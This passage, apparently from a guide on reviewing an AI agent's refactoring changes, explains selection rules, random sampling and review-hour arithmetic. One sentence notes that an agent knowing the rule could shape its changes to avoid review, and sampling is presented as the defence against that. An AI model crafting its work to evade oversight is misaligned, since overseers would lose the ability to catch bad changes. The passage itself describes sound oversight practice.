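The list omits the share of the gain that survives inlining, because good splits often do badly on it too, and including it would make the rule select almost every refactoring. The team also reviews a random tenth of the remaining changes, because otherwise it would never learn what the conditions miss, and an agent with access to the rule could produce changes that avoid review.

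Suppose the conditions select 15 of the 100 changes for review and the team samples nine of the other 85. The 24 reviews take 16 hours, which leaves 34 of the 50 hours saved. If one in twenty of the unselected changes is bad and the reviewers recognise bad changes, the team has a 37% chance of finding at least one in nine reviews. After seven weeks and 63 reviews, the chance is 96%. If the sample reveals a problem, the team can add a condition for it or sample more often.

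If even this takes more effort than the agent saves, the team should have the agent refactor less. A clean-up helps only if somebody later works on the code, so the agent should start with files that are due to change soon.
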